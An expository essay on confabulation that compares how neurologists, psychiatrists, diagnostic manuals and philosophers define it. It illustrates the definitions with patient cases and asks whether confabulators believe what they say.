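# Confabulation: how it is defined in neurology and psychiatry, and whether it expresses belief

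## What confabulation is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Confabulation is the confident statement of something for which the speaker has no good grounds, without intent to deceive. Neurologists took up the word in the early 1900s for the false memories of patients with amnesia, a severe loss of memory. Hirstein (2009), in *What is confabulation?*, gives the example of a former office worker who is asked what he did yesterday. He might reply, "I was at the office, doing the year-end inventory", although he retired twenty years ago. Many patients with amnesia say that they do not remember, but this man does not seem to know that his memory has failed, so he answers.

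Hirstein made this man up, but doctors meet patients much like him. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old heavy drinker who came into a London hospital after a neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement. C said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had actually done that job thirty years earlier than he claimed. He gave his age as 42 and the year as 1976, when it was the early 2000s. He also said that his brother had moved abroad and that they had not met for ages, although his brother was visiting him every week.

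### Lying, guessing, error, hallucination and delusion

A liar says what he thinks is false in order to mislead, but the retired man, so far as anyone can tell, is not trying to mislead anybody. Nor is he guessing, since someone who guesses knows he is doing so, and the retired man offers his answer as a memory. An ordinary error, such as misreading a calendar, is a slip in a process that mostly works, whereas he can no longer remember yesterday at all. In a perceptual hallucination, a person sees or hears what is not there. The retired man need not be seeing any shelves or ledgers to give a false account of the day before. A delusion, as psychiatrists use the word, is a belief, usually false, that someone holds firmly against clear contrary evidence, and we can't tell from the example whether the retired man would hold on to his story that firmly.

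Some of these contrasts are better supported than others. On the contrast with lying, Hirstein reports that researchers agree confabulating patients are sincere, even though most have a motive to lie, since a plausible story would make them look healthy. The best evidence for their sincerity is that some of them act on their stories. Schnider (2003), a specialist in the rehabilitation of brain-damaged patients, cites a dentist in hospital after a burst blood vessel in the brain who kept leaving the building, convinced that patients were waiting for him at his clinic. A man who only wanted to hide a bad memory would have told the story without leaving. This argument applies only to patients who act on their stories, and a single answer to a question is much weaker evidence of sincerity.

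Guessing is harder to exclude because, according to an old theory, these patients fill the gaps in their memory with whatever comes to mind. StatPearls, an online medical reference, still gives this as the hypothesis in its entry on confabulation, which is now archived. Schnider reports evidence against it. Researchers asked patients about things that do not exist ("Where is Premola?", "Who is Princess Lolita?"), so that every patient had a gap to fill. The confabulating patients were no more likely to answer than amnesic patients who did not confabulate, so a general willingness to guess is probably not what makes them confabulate.

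Healthy people misremember too, so there is no sharp line between ordinary error and confabulation. *Learn About Confabulation, Also Known as "Honest Lying"*, Fitzgerald's article for general readers, gives the example of a story from childhood or college whose details get mixed up over years of retelling. She quotes Schnider, who attributes such errors to normal changes in memory, which are most likely when the memory is weak and the false detail is plausible. Fitzgerald adds that some people embellish real events, adding a little that didn't happen. These errors are all much milder than C's belief that he is 42.

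The contrast with delusion is the least secure. According to StatPearls, confabulations look like false memories and delusions are more like false beliefs, but the two may lie on one spectrum. Schnider describes a patient in Berne who was sure that he was in Bordeaux. The man admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but said: "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" His conviction would fit the psychiatric description of delusion just given. Contrasting false memories with false beliefs is also odd, because a man who seems to remember doing yesterday's inventory presumably also believes that he did it, though whether he does believe it is disputed.

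### The medical conditions

Amnesia takes two main forms, which often occur together. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new memories, and retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the illness or injury. Neither is enough to make someone confabulate. Hirstein points out that patients with damage only to the temporal lobe freely admit that they cannot remember, including those with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in that lobe that is needed to form new memories.

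Doctors first described confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. It often follows Wernicke's encephalopathy, an acute illness with confusion, an unsteady walk and abnormal eye movements. Kopelman defends a definition in which the syndrome affects memory and learning "out of all proportion" to the rest of the mind, in a patient who is otherwise alert and responsive. One of his patients, F, was a 47-year-old secretary who had drunk three quarters of a bottle of gin and half a bottle of wine a day for about seven years. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115, the same as her doctors estimated it had been before she fell ill, but her memory score was below 50. F confabulated profusely when she came into hospital and stopped within about a month, but her memory loss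 remained, which shows that the amnesia can persist without confabulation.

An aneurysm is a pouch in the weakened wall of a blood vessel, and it can burst. The anterior communicating artery is a very short vessel at the base of the brain that joins the arteries supplying the two frontal lobes. When an aneurysm there bursts, or when surgeons repair it, some patients develop severe amnesia, and some of those patients confabulate. The usual explanation is damage to the basal forebrain, a region towards the front of the underside of the brain. This region gets its blood from the anterior communicating artery, according to the review *Basal Forebrain Impairment*. Neurologists proposed that explanation in 1986, and *Relationship between decreased cerebral blood flow and amnesia after microsurgery* still describes it as an unvalidated hypothesis.

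The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets, lies next to the basal forebrain. Schnider compares two groups of amnesic patients. Those who told false stories unprompted, and sometimes acted on them, had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or to structures directly connected with it, while those who did not confabulate mostly had damage further back, around the hippocampus.

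Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own impairment. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He used it for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed, according to Gainotti (2026) in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*. Doctors now apply it to many other impairments, including blindness, loss of language and loss of memory. A patient may deny one disability but speak sensibly about another. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe patients with paralysis who say that they can raise the arm, walk or climb stairs, and who sometimes claim to have just made a movement that they did not make. Estimates of how common this form is range from 15% to 54.1%,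 depending on how researchers test for it, and it often fades within weeks. Strictly, anosognosia is only the unawareness, and some authors call the talk that goes with it confabulation, as when a patient explains an arm that will not move by saying "My arthritis is bothering me", an example from Hirstein.

Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but deny it. The damage is in the visual areas at the back of the brain, and the eyes themselves may be healthy. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could name the hospital and the month and follow simple commands. He did not blink when something came suddenly towards his eyes, yet he said he could see. When shown a pair of scissors, he said he saw a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when his examiners corrected him, insisted that he had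 named it correctly. The doctors could not rule out delirium, a temporary state of confusion, so the case is a useful illustration of the syndrome but weak evidence about it.

Split-brain surgery is an operation for epilepsy that does not respond to other treatment. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and afterwards much of the information that reaches one half no longer gets to the other. Hirstein describes a simple demonstration in which the patient closes his eyes and the examiner puts a key in his left hand. Touch from the left hand goes to the right half of the brain, while speech comes from the left half, which has no information about the key. Asked what he is holding, the patient confidently says that it is a pen or a lighter, rather than that he has no idea. Even a nearly total cut does not always have such effects. *No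 disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeons left a small part of the bundle intact and who did as well as healthy people on tasks that normally expose the separation.

Capgras delusion is the belief that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone familiar, most often a close relative. It occurs in schizophrenia and, according to *Capgras Syndrome Triggered by Marital Separation*, in dementia and after brain injury or stroke. Nurlu, Gupta and Charlton (2024), in *Capgras Delusion in Late Onset Postpartum Psychosis and Persistent Delusional Disorder*, class it as "delusional and not hallucinatory", meaning that the patient is not seeing a face that isn't there. When asked why anyone would bother with such an imposture, one patient quoted by Hirstein answered, "Perhaps my father paid him to take care of me". The belief in the impostor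 is the delusion, and some authors call the added explanation about payment a confabulation.

### Grounds, belief and assertion

A claim is ill-grounded when the evidence or process behind it would not make it likely to be true. Such a claim can still be true. Hirstein imagines a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who gives the wrong day of the week four times running and then says, correctly, that it is Tuesday. The fifth answer is right only by luck, because the patient arrived at it in the same way as the other four. Conversely, a traveller who reads a departure time off the station board has good grounds for it even if the board is wrong that morning.

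To believe something is to take it to be true. Beliefs show in conduct as well as in talk: a man who believes that his colleagues expect him at nine will look for his coat. To assert something is to put it forward as true and to become answerable for it, so that a listener may ask how the speaker knows and may complain if the thing turns out false. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead has asserted nothing. (How exactly to define assertion is a matter on which philosophers disagree.)

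Belief and assertion can each occur without the other, though they usually go together, which makes it easy to take one as proof of the other. A juror can be convinced on the first morning that the defendant did it and never tell anyone. A dealer can swear to a buyer that a car has never been in a crash when he repaired the damage himself.

Hirstein's definition treats claiming something and believing it as separate conditions. He counts pointing and drawing as claims, as well as speech, so a claim in his sense is not always an assertion. His definition requires that confabulators believe their claims, but when he describes patients, he writes more cautiously that they "seem to believe their claims".

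### How wide the concept is, and what the speaker believes

A review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* calls most of the conditions described above "completely different disorders" from a clinical point of view, then sets out his case that a tendency to confabulate unites them. Whether it does depends on how widely the concept should apply, and specialists disagree about that. On the narrow definition, confabulation is a false memory reported by a patient with a memory disorder. This covers the retired man but not the patient who sees a white coat. On the broad definition, it is any confident, ill-grounded claim, on any subject, made without intent to deceive. This also covers Anton's syndrome, the key in the left hand and the arthritic arm. It may also cover healthy people who give wrong explanations of their own choices, and perhaps language models, which are computer programs that generate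 text and sometimes state falsehoods fluently. A concept this broad might identify something real that all these cases share, or it might only give one name to several unrelated failures.

The other question is whether the speaker believes what he says and whether he is asserting it. The dentist who kept leaving the hospital seems to have believed what he said, because his conduct matched his words. Beccherle and colleagues describe other patients who deny that they are paralysed but act as if they knew that the arm would not move, so their words and conduct suggest opposite beliefs. Asserting something also makes a speaker answerable for it, and it is not obvious how far the retired man can answer for a claim about yesterday when he has no memory of yesterday to check it against.

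## How neurology and psychiatry have defined confabulation

Korsakoff's syndrome is named after Sergei Korsakoff, a Russian psychiatrist. In 1889 he described patients with severe memory loss who made false statements about their past and thought they were right. He called these errors pseudo-reminiscences, or illusions of memory. Dalla Barba and Kopelman (2016), in *Confabulations and related disorders*, quote his explanation that the patients confused "old recollections with present impressions". C, the patient who moved an old job forward by thirty years, would have fitted that description well.

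Korsakoff called the illness "cerebropathia psychica toxaemica" and knew it could follow typhoid fever or an obstructed bowel as well as heavy drinking. According to INHN's *wernicke korsakoff syndrome*, the German neurologist Friedrich Jolly introduced the present name in 1897, and Karl Bonhoeffer, also German, did much to link the syndrome to alcohol. The word "confabulation" also came from this German work, but it is unclear who used it first.

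### Who first used the word, and for what

Dalla Barba and Kopelman suggest that either Carl Wernicke in 1900 or Bonhoeffer in 1904 was the first to use the word in its technical sense, but add that we may never know. They also cite a 1912 French textbook in which the psychiatrist Chaslin put "the Germans' Confabulations" in brackets after false memories and pseudo-reminiscences in a paragraph heading. Another account credits Emil Kraepelin in 1886, which would make the technical use older than Korsakoff's paper. This is hard to reconcile with *Confabulations (I)* by Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), which lists Kraepelin with Bonhoeffer, Wernicke and Arnold Pick among those who used the word after Korsakoff. Kraepelin did write about falsified memories in 1886, and the two accounts may disagree only about whether he already called them confabulations.

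In 1901, Bonhoeffer distinguished two kinds of confabulation, according to *Confabulation*, a review for psychiatrists in Psychiatric Times. In a "confabulation of embarrassment", which later writers called momentary, the patient covers up a memory gap that has just come to light. A spontaneous confabulation goes well beyond what is needed to cover a gap and is often fantastic, meaning grossly implausible. Kraepelin made a similar distinction between simple confabulations, which get a fact, a time or a detail slightly wrong, and fantastic ones, which are bizarre or exaggerated. He described the fantastic kind in patients with psychosis and with paralytic dementia, a late effect of syphilis on the brain.

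The narrow definition therefore fits Korsakoff's patients but not all of the early usage, so defending it requires a better argument than precedent. Memory loss alone could not explain Bonhoeffer's second kind of confabulation. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues note that writers since then have linked the word both to memory disorders and to fantastic storytelling with little or no memory loss.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

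In the 1960s George Talland, who studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, defined confabulation as a factually incorrect verbal statement, but excluded deliberate falsehoods, random guesses, fantastic elaborations and the chaotic talk that goes with hallucinations. He also excluded systematic delusions unless they came from the patient's disorientation in time. His definition could therefore cover a man who thinks he is 42 because he has lost track of the last twenty years, but not one who believes that the secret service is following him. It also excludes much of what Bonhoeffer had called spontaneous confabulation.

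In 1972, N. Berlyne defined confabulation as "a falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness in association with an organically derived ...", a definition that later writers often quote. "Clear consciousness" excludes patients with delirium, and "organically derived" means that a physical disease or injury must have caused the amnesia. Healthy people who misremember are therefore not confabulating in Berlyne's sense.

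Berlyne kept Bonhoeffer's two kinds of confabulation, momentary and fantastic. In his account, momentary confabulations are brief, always answer a question that probes the patient's memory, and consist of real memories moved to the wrong time. Fantastic confabulations come without a question, last longer, are usually grandiose, and are obvious in everyday conversation. His division sorts confabulations by trigger, length and content at once, and assumes that the three go together.

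Michael Kopelman dropped that assumption in 1987 and sorted confabulations only by what triggered them. A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question or a memory test, and a spontaneous one comes unprompted. Kopelman found that provoked confabulations were common when amnesic patients took memory tests, and that they resembled the mistakes healthy people make when recalling something after a long delay. He proposed that everyone reconstructs the past to some extent and that the reconstruction goes wrong more often when the memory is weak, so a provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a poor memory. He thought spontaneous confabulation was rarer and came from amnesia combined with poor frontal lobe function.

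Kopelman's scheme sorts cases of confabulation differently from Berlyne's. A patient can tell a wild story in answer to a question, or volunteer a dull and plausible one, and only Kopelman's scheme can classify either patient. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) presents the difference as a change of terms, with Kopelman's "provoked" replacing Berlyne's "momentary" and "spontaneous" replacing "fantastic".

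Doctors still mix the two vocabularies. Erbil, Akay and Koparal (2025), in *A Diagnostic Challenge*, describe a 45-year-old man with liver disease from drinking who had been talking about unrealistic events for three months. His memory was mildly impaired, but he knew who he was, where he was and the date. The psychiatrists diagnosed Korsakoff's syndrome, partly because they took his "grandiose thought content" as a sign of momentary confabulation. Berlyne considered grandiose content a mark of the fantastic kind, so a reader who saw only the word "momentary" in this man's notes would picture a quite different patient.

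Researchers also use "spontaneous" loosely by applying it to patients as well as to statements. Psychiatric Times retells Schnider's case of a 62-year-old woman who confabulated after a stroke. Asked whether she recognised one of her examiners, she named him correctly and said that they had done physiotherapy together that morning. She had had physiotherapy, but not with him. She added that he had shown her a camel made of dots, which was a memory of a test she had taken two weeks before. She was answering a question and misplacing real memories, so her answer clearly meets Berlyne's criteria for momentary confabulation. The review nevertheless presents her as a patient with spontaneous confabulations, which may describe her behaviour in general but does not describe this answer.

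The way researchers measure confabulation adds to the difficulty. The most established test, Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, has 165 questions in eleven areas. A shorter Spanish version asks patients what they ate for dinner last night and what they did on March 13, 1985. Nearly everyone should answer "I don't know" to the second question. Caetano and colleagues point out that the battery can record only provoked confabulations, because it works by asking questions, but they add that patients who confabulate on it also tend to do so unasked. To measure spontaneous confabulation, researchers have to rely on people who observe the patient from day to day, who can now use a 20-item rating scale called the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List.

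None of the definitions so far specifies how many false answers make someone a confabulator. Dalla Barba and Kopelman complain that published studies seldom report how much their patients confabulate, so the same comparison can include someone who did it once or twice and someone who does it about everything. They liken this to studying the inability to find words by comparing people who lose a word or two with people who have a severe language disorder.

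### Schnider's four forms

Armin Schnider thinks that two kinds of confabulation are too few. He distinguishes four forms by how each might come about, as Lorente-Rovira and colleagues describe.

- **Intrusions in memory tests**, or simple provoked confabulations, are false items that slip into an answer. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may hear an altered fairy tale called "Goldilocks and the Four Bears" and retell it with three bears, an example from Psychiatric Times. Schnider does not think that these errors have any specific mechanism, and healthy people make them too.
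- **Momentary confabulations** are false statements that a patient makes in conversation, or in some other situation that prompts him to comment. They are plausible in themselves, though they may not fit the patient's health or circumstances. They run from a single remark to an elaborate and wholly invented story, and they are the most common form.
- **Fantastic confabulations** have no basis in reality and make no logical sense. Patients do not act on them.
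- **Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations** occur together with severe amnesia and disorientation, and patients do act on them. Schnider attributes this form to a failure of what he calls reality filtering, a proposed brain function that marks whether a memory that has come to mind concerns the present.

Schnider changed the meanings of the older terms again. Berlyne's momentary confabulations were brief and made of real memories, but Schnider's can be long and entirely invented. Kopelman called a confabulation "spontaneous" when nobody had asked a question that prompted it, whereas Schnider uses the word mainly when what the patient does matches what he says. If a nurse asks the dentist where he is going and he replies that he has patients waiting, his answer is provoked in Kopelman's sense but still part of a behaviourally spontaneous confabulation in Schnider's.

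Group studies are needed to establish whether the four forms separate in real patients, and Lorente-Rovira and colleagues found no evidence that settled the question. Schnider's classification still has an advantage over the others because it records whether patients act on what they say, which is some of the best evidence that they believe it. If patients do not act on fantastic confabulations, we have the least evidence of belief for the most extravagant stories.

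The cognitive scientist Max Coltheart has proposed three forms instead. He keeps spontaneous confabulation and splits the provoked kind in two, according to whether the patient is trying to recall something or just answering a question. He says healthy people also confabulate, as part of "a drive for understanding". Dalla Barba and Kopelman wonder whether any of these counts is right, or whether confabulations lie on a continuum from provoked to spontaneous.

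### Honest lying and incongruous statements

The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch gave the best-known short description of confabulation in 1989, calling it "honest lying". In his fuller definition, it is a symptom of many neurological disorders and some psychiatric ones, such as schizophrenia. The patient typically does not intend to deceive and is unaware that what he says is false. Moscovitch traced confabulation to damage in the parts of the brain that reconstruct memories. He and Asaf Gilboa later added that patients may act on their confabulations, and took this as a sign of genuine belief.

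Not everyone has considered confabulation "honest". Psychiatric Times cites a 1986 paper that treated it as an extreme form of lying. The review opens with the case of Mr A, a 73-year-old former businessman whose memory was badly impaired after an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery burst. He told stories about the staff of his nursing home, including that they were sleeping with him. There was no evidence for the stories, and the staff called him "a liar and a troublemaker". By Moscovitch's definition he was neither, if he did not know the stories were false. The review clearly presents patients like him as sincere, but it reports nothing Mr A did that would prove he was.

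Under Dalla Barba's definition, patients confabulate when they say or do things that are "unintentionally incongruous" with their past, their background, and their present and future situation. Loterre's *confabulation*, an entry in a French online thesaurus of scientific terms, quotes this 2017 version, which avoids the word "false". An earlier version left out the future. Adding it fits Dalla Barba's theory that confabulating patients still know there is a past, a present and a future but mistake their habits and routines for particular events or plans. A retired office worker who says he was at work yesterday might equally say he is going there tomorrow. That plan is incongruous with his situation, although it isn't strictly a false memory.

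Dalla Barba's definition includes actions, so a patient can confabulate without speaking, as the dentist arguably did each time he set off for his clinic. The definition does not mention memory. Loterre adds that by introducing the quotation with "a memory disorder characterized by" and by stating that patients use confabulation to compensate for their poor memory. Readers who find the definition there will take it to be much narrower than Dalla Barba's wording.

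### The diagnostic manuals

The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) defines confabulation, under code MB21.3, as "the filling of memory gaps with fabricated, distorted, or misinterpreted memories". These memories may be "about oneself or the world", and the patient must fill the gaps "without the conscious intention to deceive". Find-A-Code's *MB21.3 Confabulation* (2025) reproduces the entry, and World Of Taxonomy's *Confabulation* has identical wording.

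This is close to the narrow definition, but the entry does not mention brain damage or require a diagnosis of amnesia. Amnesia has its own code, MB21.1, which Find-A-Code's *MB21.1 Amnesia* (2026) gives as an inability to recall past experiences, especially where one would expect recall. A doctor could record confabulation without amnesia, or amnesia without confabulation. The entry's weak point is its opening phrase, "the filling of memory gaps", which is a disputed theory about why patients confabulate. If the theory is wrong, a literal reading of the entry would exclude many of the patients for whom the WHO presumably wrote it. Berlyne's definition avoids this risk because it only requires that the false memory and the amnesia occur together.

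American psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in a revised fifth edition (DSM-5-TR). The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Neurocognitive Disorders Supplement* (2022) includes the diagnosis "alcohol-induced major NCD, nonamnestic-confabulatory type". NCD stands for neurocognitive disorder, a decline in memory, attention or other mental abilities. The "non" must apply to the whole compound, since the counterpart is an "amnestic-confabulatory" type, so the name does not describe patients who confabulate without amnesia. The manual thus pairs amnesia with confabulation in people whose drinking has damaged their memory. Bonhoeffer knew the same clinical picture, but the subtype's name does not specify which statements count as confabulation.

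### Beyond memory

In 1965 the American neurologist Norman Geschwind used "confabulation" for errors that need not involve memory. He was writing about disconnection syndromes, in which damage cuts the links between areas of the brain that may each still work. When the area that produces speech no longer receives information from the areas that deal with sight or touch, some patients give a wrong answer about what is in front of them instead of saying that they cannot tell. Geschwind called this confabulation. A split-brain patient who holds a key in his left hand and says it is a pen confabulates in the same sense.

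The broad definition extends confabulation from amnesia to disconnection syndromes by analogy, because in both the speaker answers as though he had information he lacks. In amnesia the missing information is about the past, and in a disconnection syndrome it is about the present. Kopelman argued in 2010 for a narrower definition that keeps the word for false memories that arise unintentionally in a neurological amnesia. He wanted to separate confabulation from delusions and anosognosia because he thought the word loses its meaning if it covers disorders with different causes.

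Common usage has nevertheless followed Geschwind's. Dalla Barba and Kopelman edited a special issue of the journal *Cortex* on confabulation, and one of its sixteen papers was about people with damage to the right half of the brain who deny that their left limbs belong to them. Another was about false confessions, and described how solitary confinement and other pressures can lead a healthy person to distrust his own memory and accept a false account of what he did. In their editorial, Dalla Barba and Kopelman write that patients with paralysis "confabulate about it", but that these are not "memory confabulations". So even Kopelman, at least when writing with a colleague, uses the word for something he would rather exclude.

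Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, divide their patients' errors into "mnestic" confabulations, which concern memory, and "non-mnestic" ones, which include Capgras delusion. All twenty patients acted on false memories, so they would also count as confabulating on the narrow definition. All twenty also found strangers' faces familiar (Fregoli syndrome), and fifteen insisted that there were two of something, such as a house or hospital. The two kinds of error often occur together, which seems to favour a broad concept. But Triviño and colleagues note that other patients have only one kind, and they take this as a sign that the two have different causes in the brain, as Kopelman would expect.

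Germán Berrios, a historian of psychiatry and one of Lorente-Rovira's co-authors, goes further and suggests that a tendency to make inexact or false statements when a conversation calls for an answer may vary across the whole population, much as height does. Patients would then be at one end of the range, and there would be no natural line at which confabulation began. Schnider disagrees. He thinks healthy people's false memories mostly arise when they first take something in, whereas patients go wrong when they try to retrieve it. But he also finds his first form of confabulation, intrusions in memory tests, in healthy people, so his classification separates the two groups less sharply than his theory does.

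### The definitions compared

| Definition | Must it be false? | About memory? | Verbal? | Due to brain damage? | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlyne (1972) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with amnesia | Not stated |
| Kopelman (2010) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with amnesia | Not stated, but unintentional |
| Moscovitch (1989) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, though he includes schizophrenia | Patient is unaware that it is false |
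| Dalla Barba (2017) | Must be incongruous | Not stated | No, actions count | Not stated | Not stated, but unintentional |
| Schnider's four forms | Yes | Yes | No, conduct matters in one form | Not for every form | Clearest in the form that patients act on |
| ICD-11 | Fabricated, distorted or misinterpreted | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but no conscious intent to deceive |
| Geschwind (1965) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

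The last column is the vaguest. Most of these authors exclude an intention to deceive, which is a weaker condition than requiring belief. A man who blurts out the first thing that comes into his head does not intend to deceive anybody, but he may not believe what he said. Even Moscovitch's condition leaves room for doubt, because someone can be unaware that a statement is false without having any view about whether it is true. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues include belief in their working definition, and Hirstein includes it in his list of six conditions. But most of the clinical definitions in the table leave it open whether the patient believes his story, so a correct diagnosis of confabulation does not show that he does.

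Three patients illustrate the differences. The first is Mr A. The second is a woman with a normal memory whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke. When her doctor asks her to raise it, she says she has just done so. The third is a man with schizophrenia, no known brain injury and no amnesia, who adds something when he retells a short story he has heard. Nathaniel-James and Frith, whose study Psychiatric Times describes, counted any such addition as a confabulation.

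| Definition | Mr A | Woman with a paralysed arm | Man with schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlyne | Yes | No | No |
| Kopelman | Yes | No | No |
| Moscovitch | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if unaware of the error |
| Dalla Barba | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Schnider's four forms | Yes, probably momentary | No | Yes, as an intrusion |
| ICD-11 | Yes, if he is filling a gap | Doubtful | Yes, if he is filling a gap |
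| Geschwind | Yes, in the older sense | Yes, if the speech area lacks information about the arm | No |

If Mr A is sincere, he counts as confabulating under every definition. The ICD-11 entry does not fit him as neatly, though, because it is hard to say which gap in his memory a story about sleeping with the staff would fill.

Kopelman's definition explicitly excludes the woman, and Berlyne's excludes her by requiring amnesia. Dalla Barba's wording includes her, whether or not he meant it to, because her claim is plainly incongruous with her present situation. Under ICD-11, whether she is confabulating depends on how a doctor interprets her claim. "I have just raised it" is about the past, though only a second or two ago, so a doctor could treat it as a fabricated memory. The entry would not apply if she had said "I can raise it", which seems to be the same symptom.

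The man with schizophrenia reveals a difficulty in Kopelman's position. His error is much like the provoked confabulations that Kopelman described in 1987 and compared with the mistakes of healthy people. The 2010 definition excludes it because he has no neurological amnesia, but would include the same addition to the same story if Mr A had made it. Kopelman could reply that the cause matters more than the wording of the answer. That is reasonable for spontaneous confabulation, which he attributes to disease, but harder to defend for provoked confabulation, which he thinks may result from a normal process.

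## Philosophers' definitions, tested on cases

Most philosophers who define confabulation do so by what is wrong with the claim, without referring to the speaker's illness. Hirstein arrived at his definition by criticizing the traditional one, in which a confabulation is a false report about a memory. He objects to "false", to "report" and to "about a memory".

He argues against requiring confabulations to be false by citing the patient who was right that it was Tuesday, but only by luck. If confabulations had to be false, a patient who answered "Tuesday" every day would be confabulating on six days of the week but not on the seventh, although nothing about him had changed. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker 2017) adds the case of a hypochondriac who, on little or no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did in fact have a thyroid cancer that nobody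 detected.

These patients are imaginary, but one possible case is enough to show that a confabulation need not be false. Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, also rejects the requirement that confabulations be false, but he allows that it may be "good enough" for most clinical purposes because most confabulations are false.

Hirstein argues against defining confabulation as a "report", citing studies in which researchers counted wordless responses as confabulations. In one, doctors temporarily disabled one half of the patient's brain, and the patient pointed with one hand to the fabric he thought he had felt with the other. In another, patients copied drawings from memory and added features missing from the originals. These examples show how researchers use the word "confabulation", but a critic could reply that they use it too loosely, or that pointing is a kind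 of report.

The argument against the "about a memory" requirement is the weakest. Hirstein notes that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome often make things up on the spot, without drawing on any real memory. But a false memory can be entirely invented, so the narrow definition still covers these patients. Hirstein also complains that the requirement excludes "by fiat" (without argument) both split-brain patients and patients who deny their paralysis. But Kopelman does argue for excluding them, on the grounds that their disorders have different causes.

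Dropping the traditional requirements without replacing them would leave too little to distinguish confabulation. Hirstein considers "a false claim made without intent to deceive", a definition that Moscovitch's "honest lying" might suggest. It would include jokes, irony, stories and every honest mistake, but would still exclude the patient who says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, because that claim is true.

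### Hirstein's six conditions

Hirstein's own definition concerns the grounds for a claim and the speaker's failure to notice how poor they are. He imagines a speaker called Jan and lets *p* stand for any claim. Jan confabulates that *p* if she meets all six of these conditions, and only then:

1. Jan claims that *p*, in words or otherwise.
2. Jan believes that *p*. This condition is there because confabulators are sincere.
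3. Jan's thought that *p* is ill-grounded. This replaces the requirement of falsity, and it refers to the fault that produced the claim.
4. Jan does not know that her thought is ill-grounded. She has failed to catch the fault.
5. Jan should know that her thought is ill-grounded. If her brain were working properly, she would have caught it.
6. Jan is confident that *p*. Hirstein includes this because confabulating patients speak with complete certainty.

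The patient who says "Tuesday" meets all six on the day he is right, just as he did on the days he was wrong.

Conditions 3 and 4 correspond to the two stages in Hirstein's theory of what causes confabulation. First, injury or disease damages a source of knowledge, such as memory, sight or the sense of one's own body. Then the executive processes that normally test and correct memories and perceptions fail. These processes depend on the front part of the brain. Hirstein argues that someone with only the first kind of damage would notice the problem, admit it and look for help.

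Amnesic patients with damage around the hippocampus fit this theory well, since they say they cannot remember. Patients with Anton's syndrome also fit, provided they have frontal damage as well as the damage that blinds them. Split-brain patients fit less easily, because their operation does not remove any of the frontal lobes. Hirstein suggests that cutting the connections between the two orbitofrontal regions may have the same effect as damaging the regions themselves. This is a guess, and without it the theory does not cover the patient with the key in his left hand.

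The theory must also explain why a patient who denies that her arm is paralysed can be sensible about everything else. Hirstein thinks people may have many separate checks for different kinds of information, so that one can fail while the others still work.

Hirstein's six conditions do not mention brain damage, so healthy people can meet them too. He welcomes this, citing the false memories that psychologists have produced in healthy people as a reason not to reserve the word "confabulation" for patients.

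Bernecker finds condition 4 too weak because Jan could meet it while believing that her thought is baseless, as long as her reasons were not good enough for that belief to count as knowledge. He would instead require that she have no justified belief that it is baseless. This change is small, and condition 6 already excludes most of the cases he has in mind, since few people are confident of something they think is baseless.

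### Who "should know" better

Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, make the more serious objection that definitions of this type do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. A speaker can meet all of Hirstein's conditions without confabulating.

Bortolotti's *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis. Delusions and Confabulations* discusses two cases. FD, a woman whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke, said yes when her doctor asked whether she was clapping, though the arm lay still. Bortolotti thinks FD should know better, because she should be able to see the arm and remember what people have told her about it. In the other case, a healthy shopper picks one of two identical nightgowns because it is on her right, then says she preferred its colour. Psychologists have found something very similar in experiments. Both women meet Hirstein's conditions, so the conditions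 do not separate a patient from a healthy person who has explained her choice wrongly.

Hirstein could accept this, since he never meant to define an illness. Superstitions are a bigger problem for him. Bortolotti mentions the belief that a full moon causes accidents as a problem for definitions of delusion, and it looks like a problem for Hirstein's definition too. Someone who asserts it confidently has an ill-grounded belief and arguably should know it is ill-grounded, but few people would say he was confabulating. Hirstein's best reply is that a healthy brain can pick up superstitions, so condition 5 does not apply to this man. That reply depends heavily on what "should know" means.

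Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what he cannot do. Bortolotti confirms, in a comment under her blog post *Confabulatory explanations*, that she and Cox used this principle against Hirstein. If brain damage prevents a patient from noticing that his claim is baseless, it seems wrong to say that he should have noticed.

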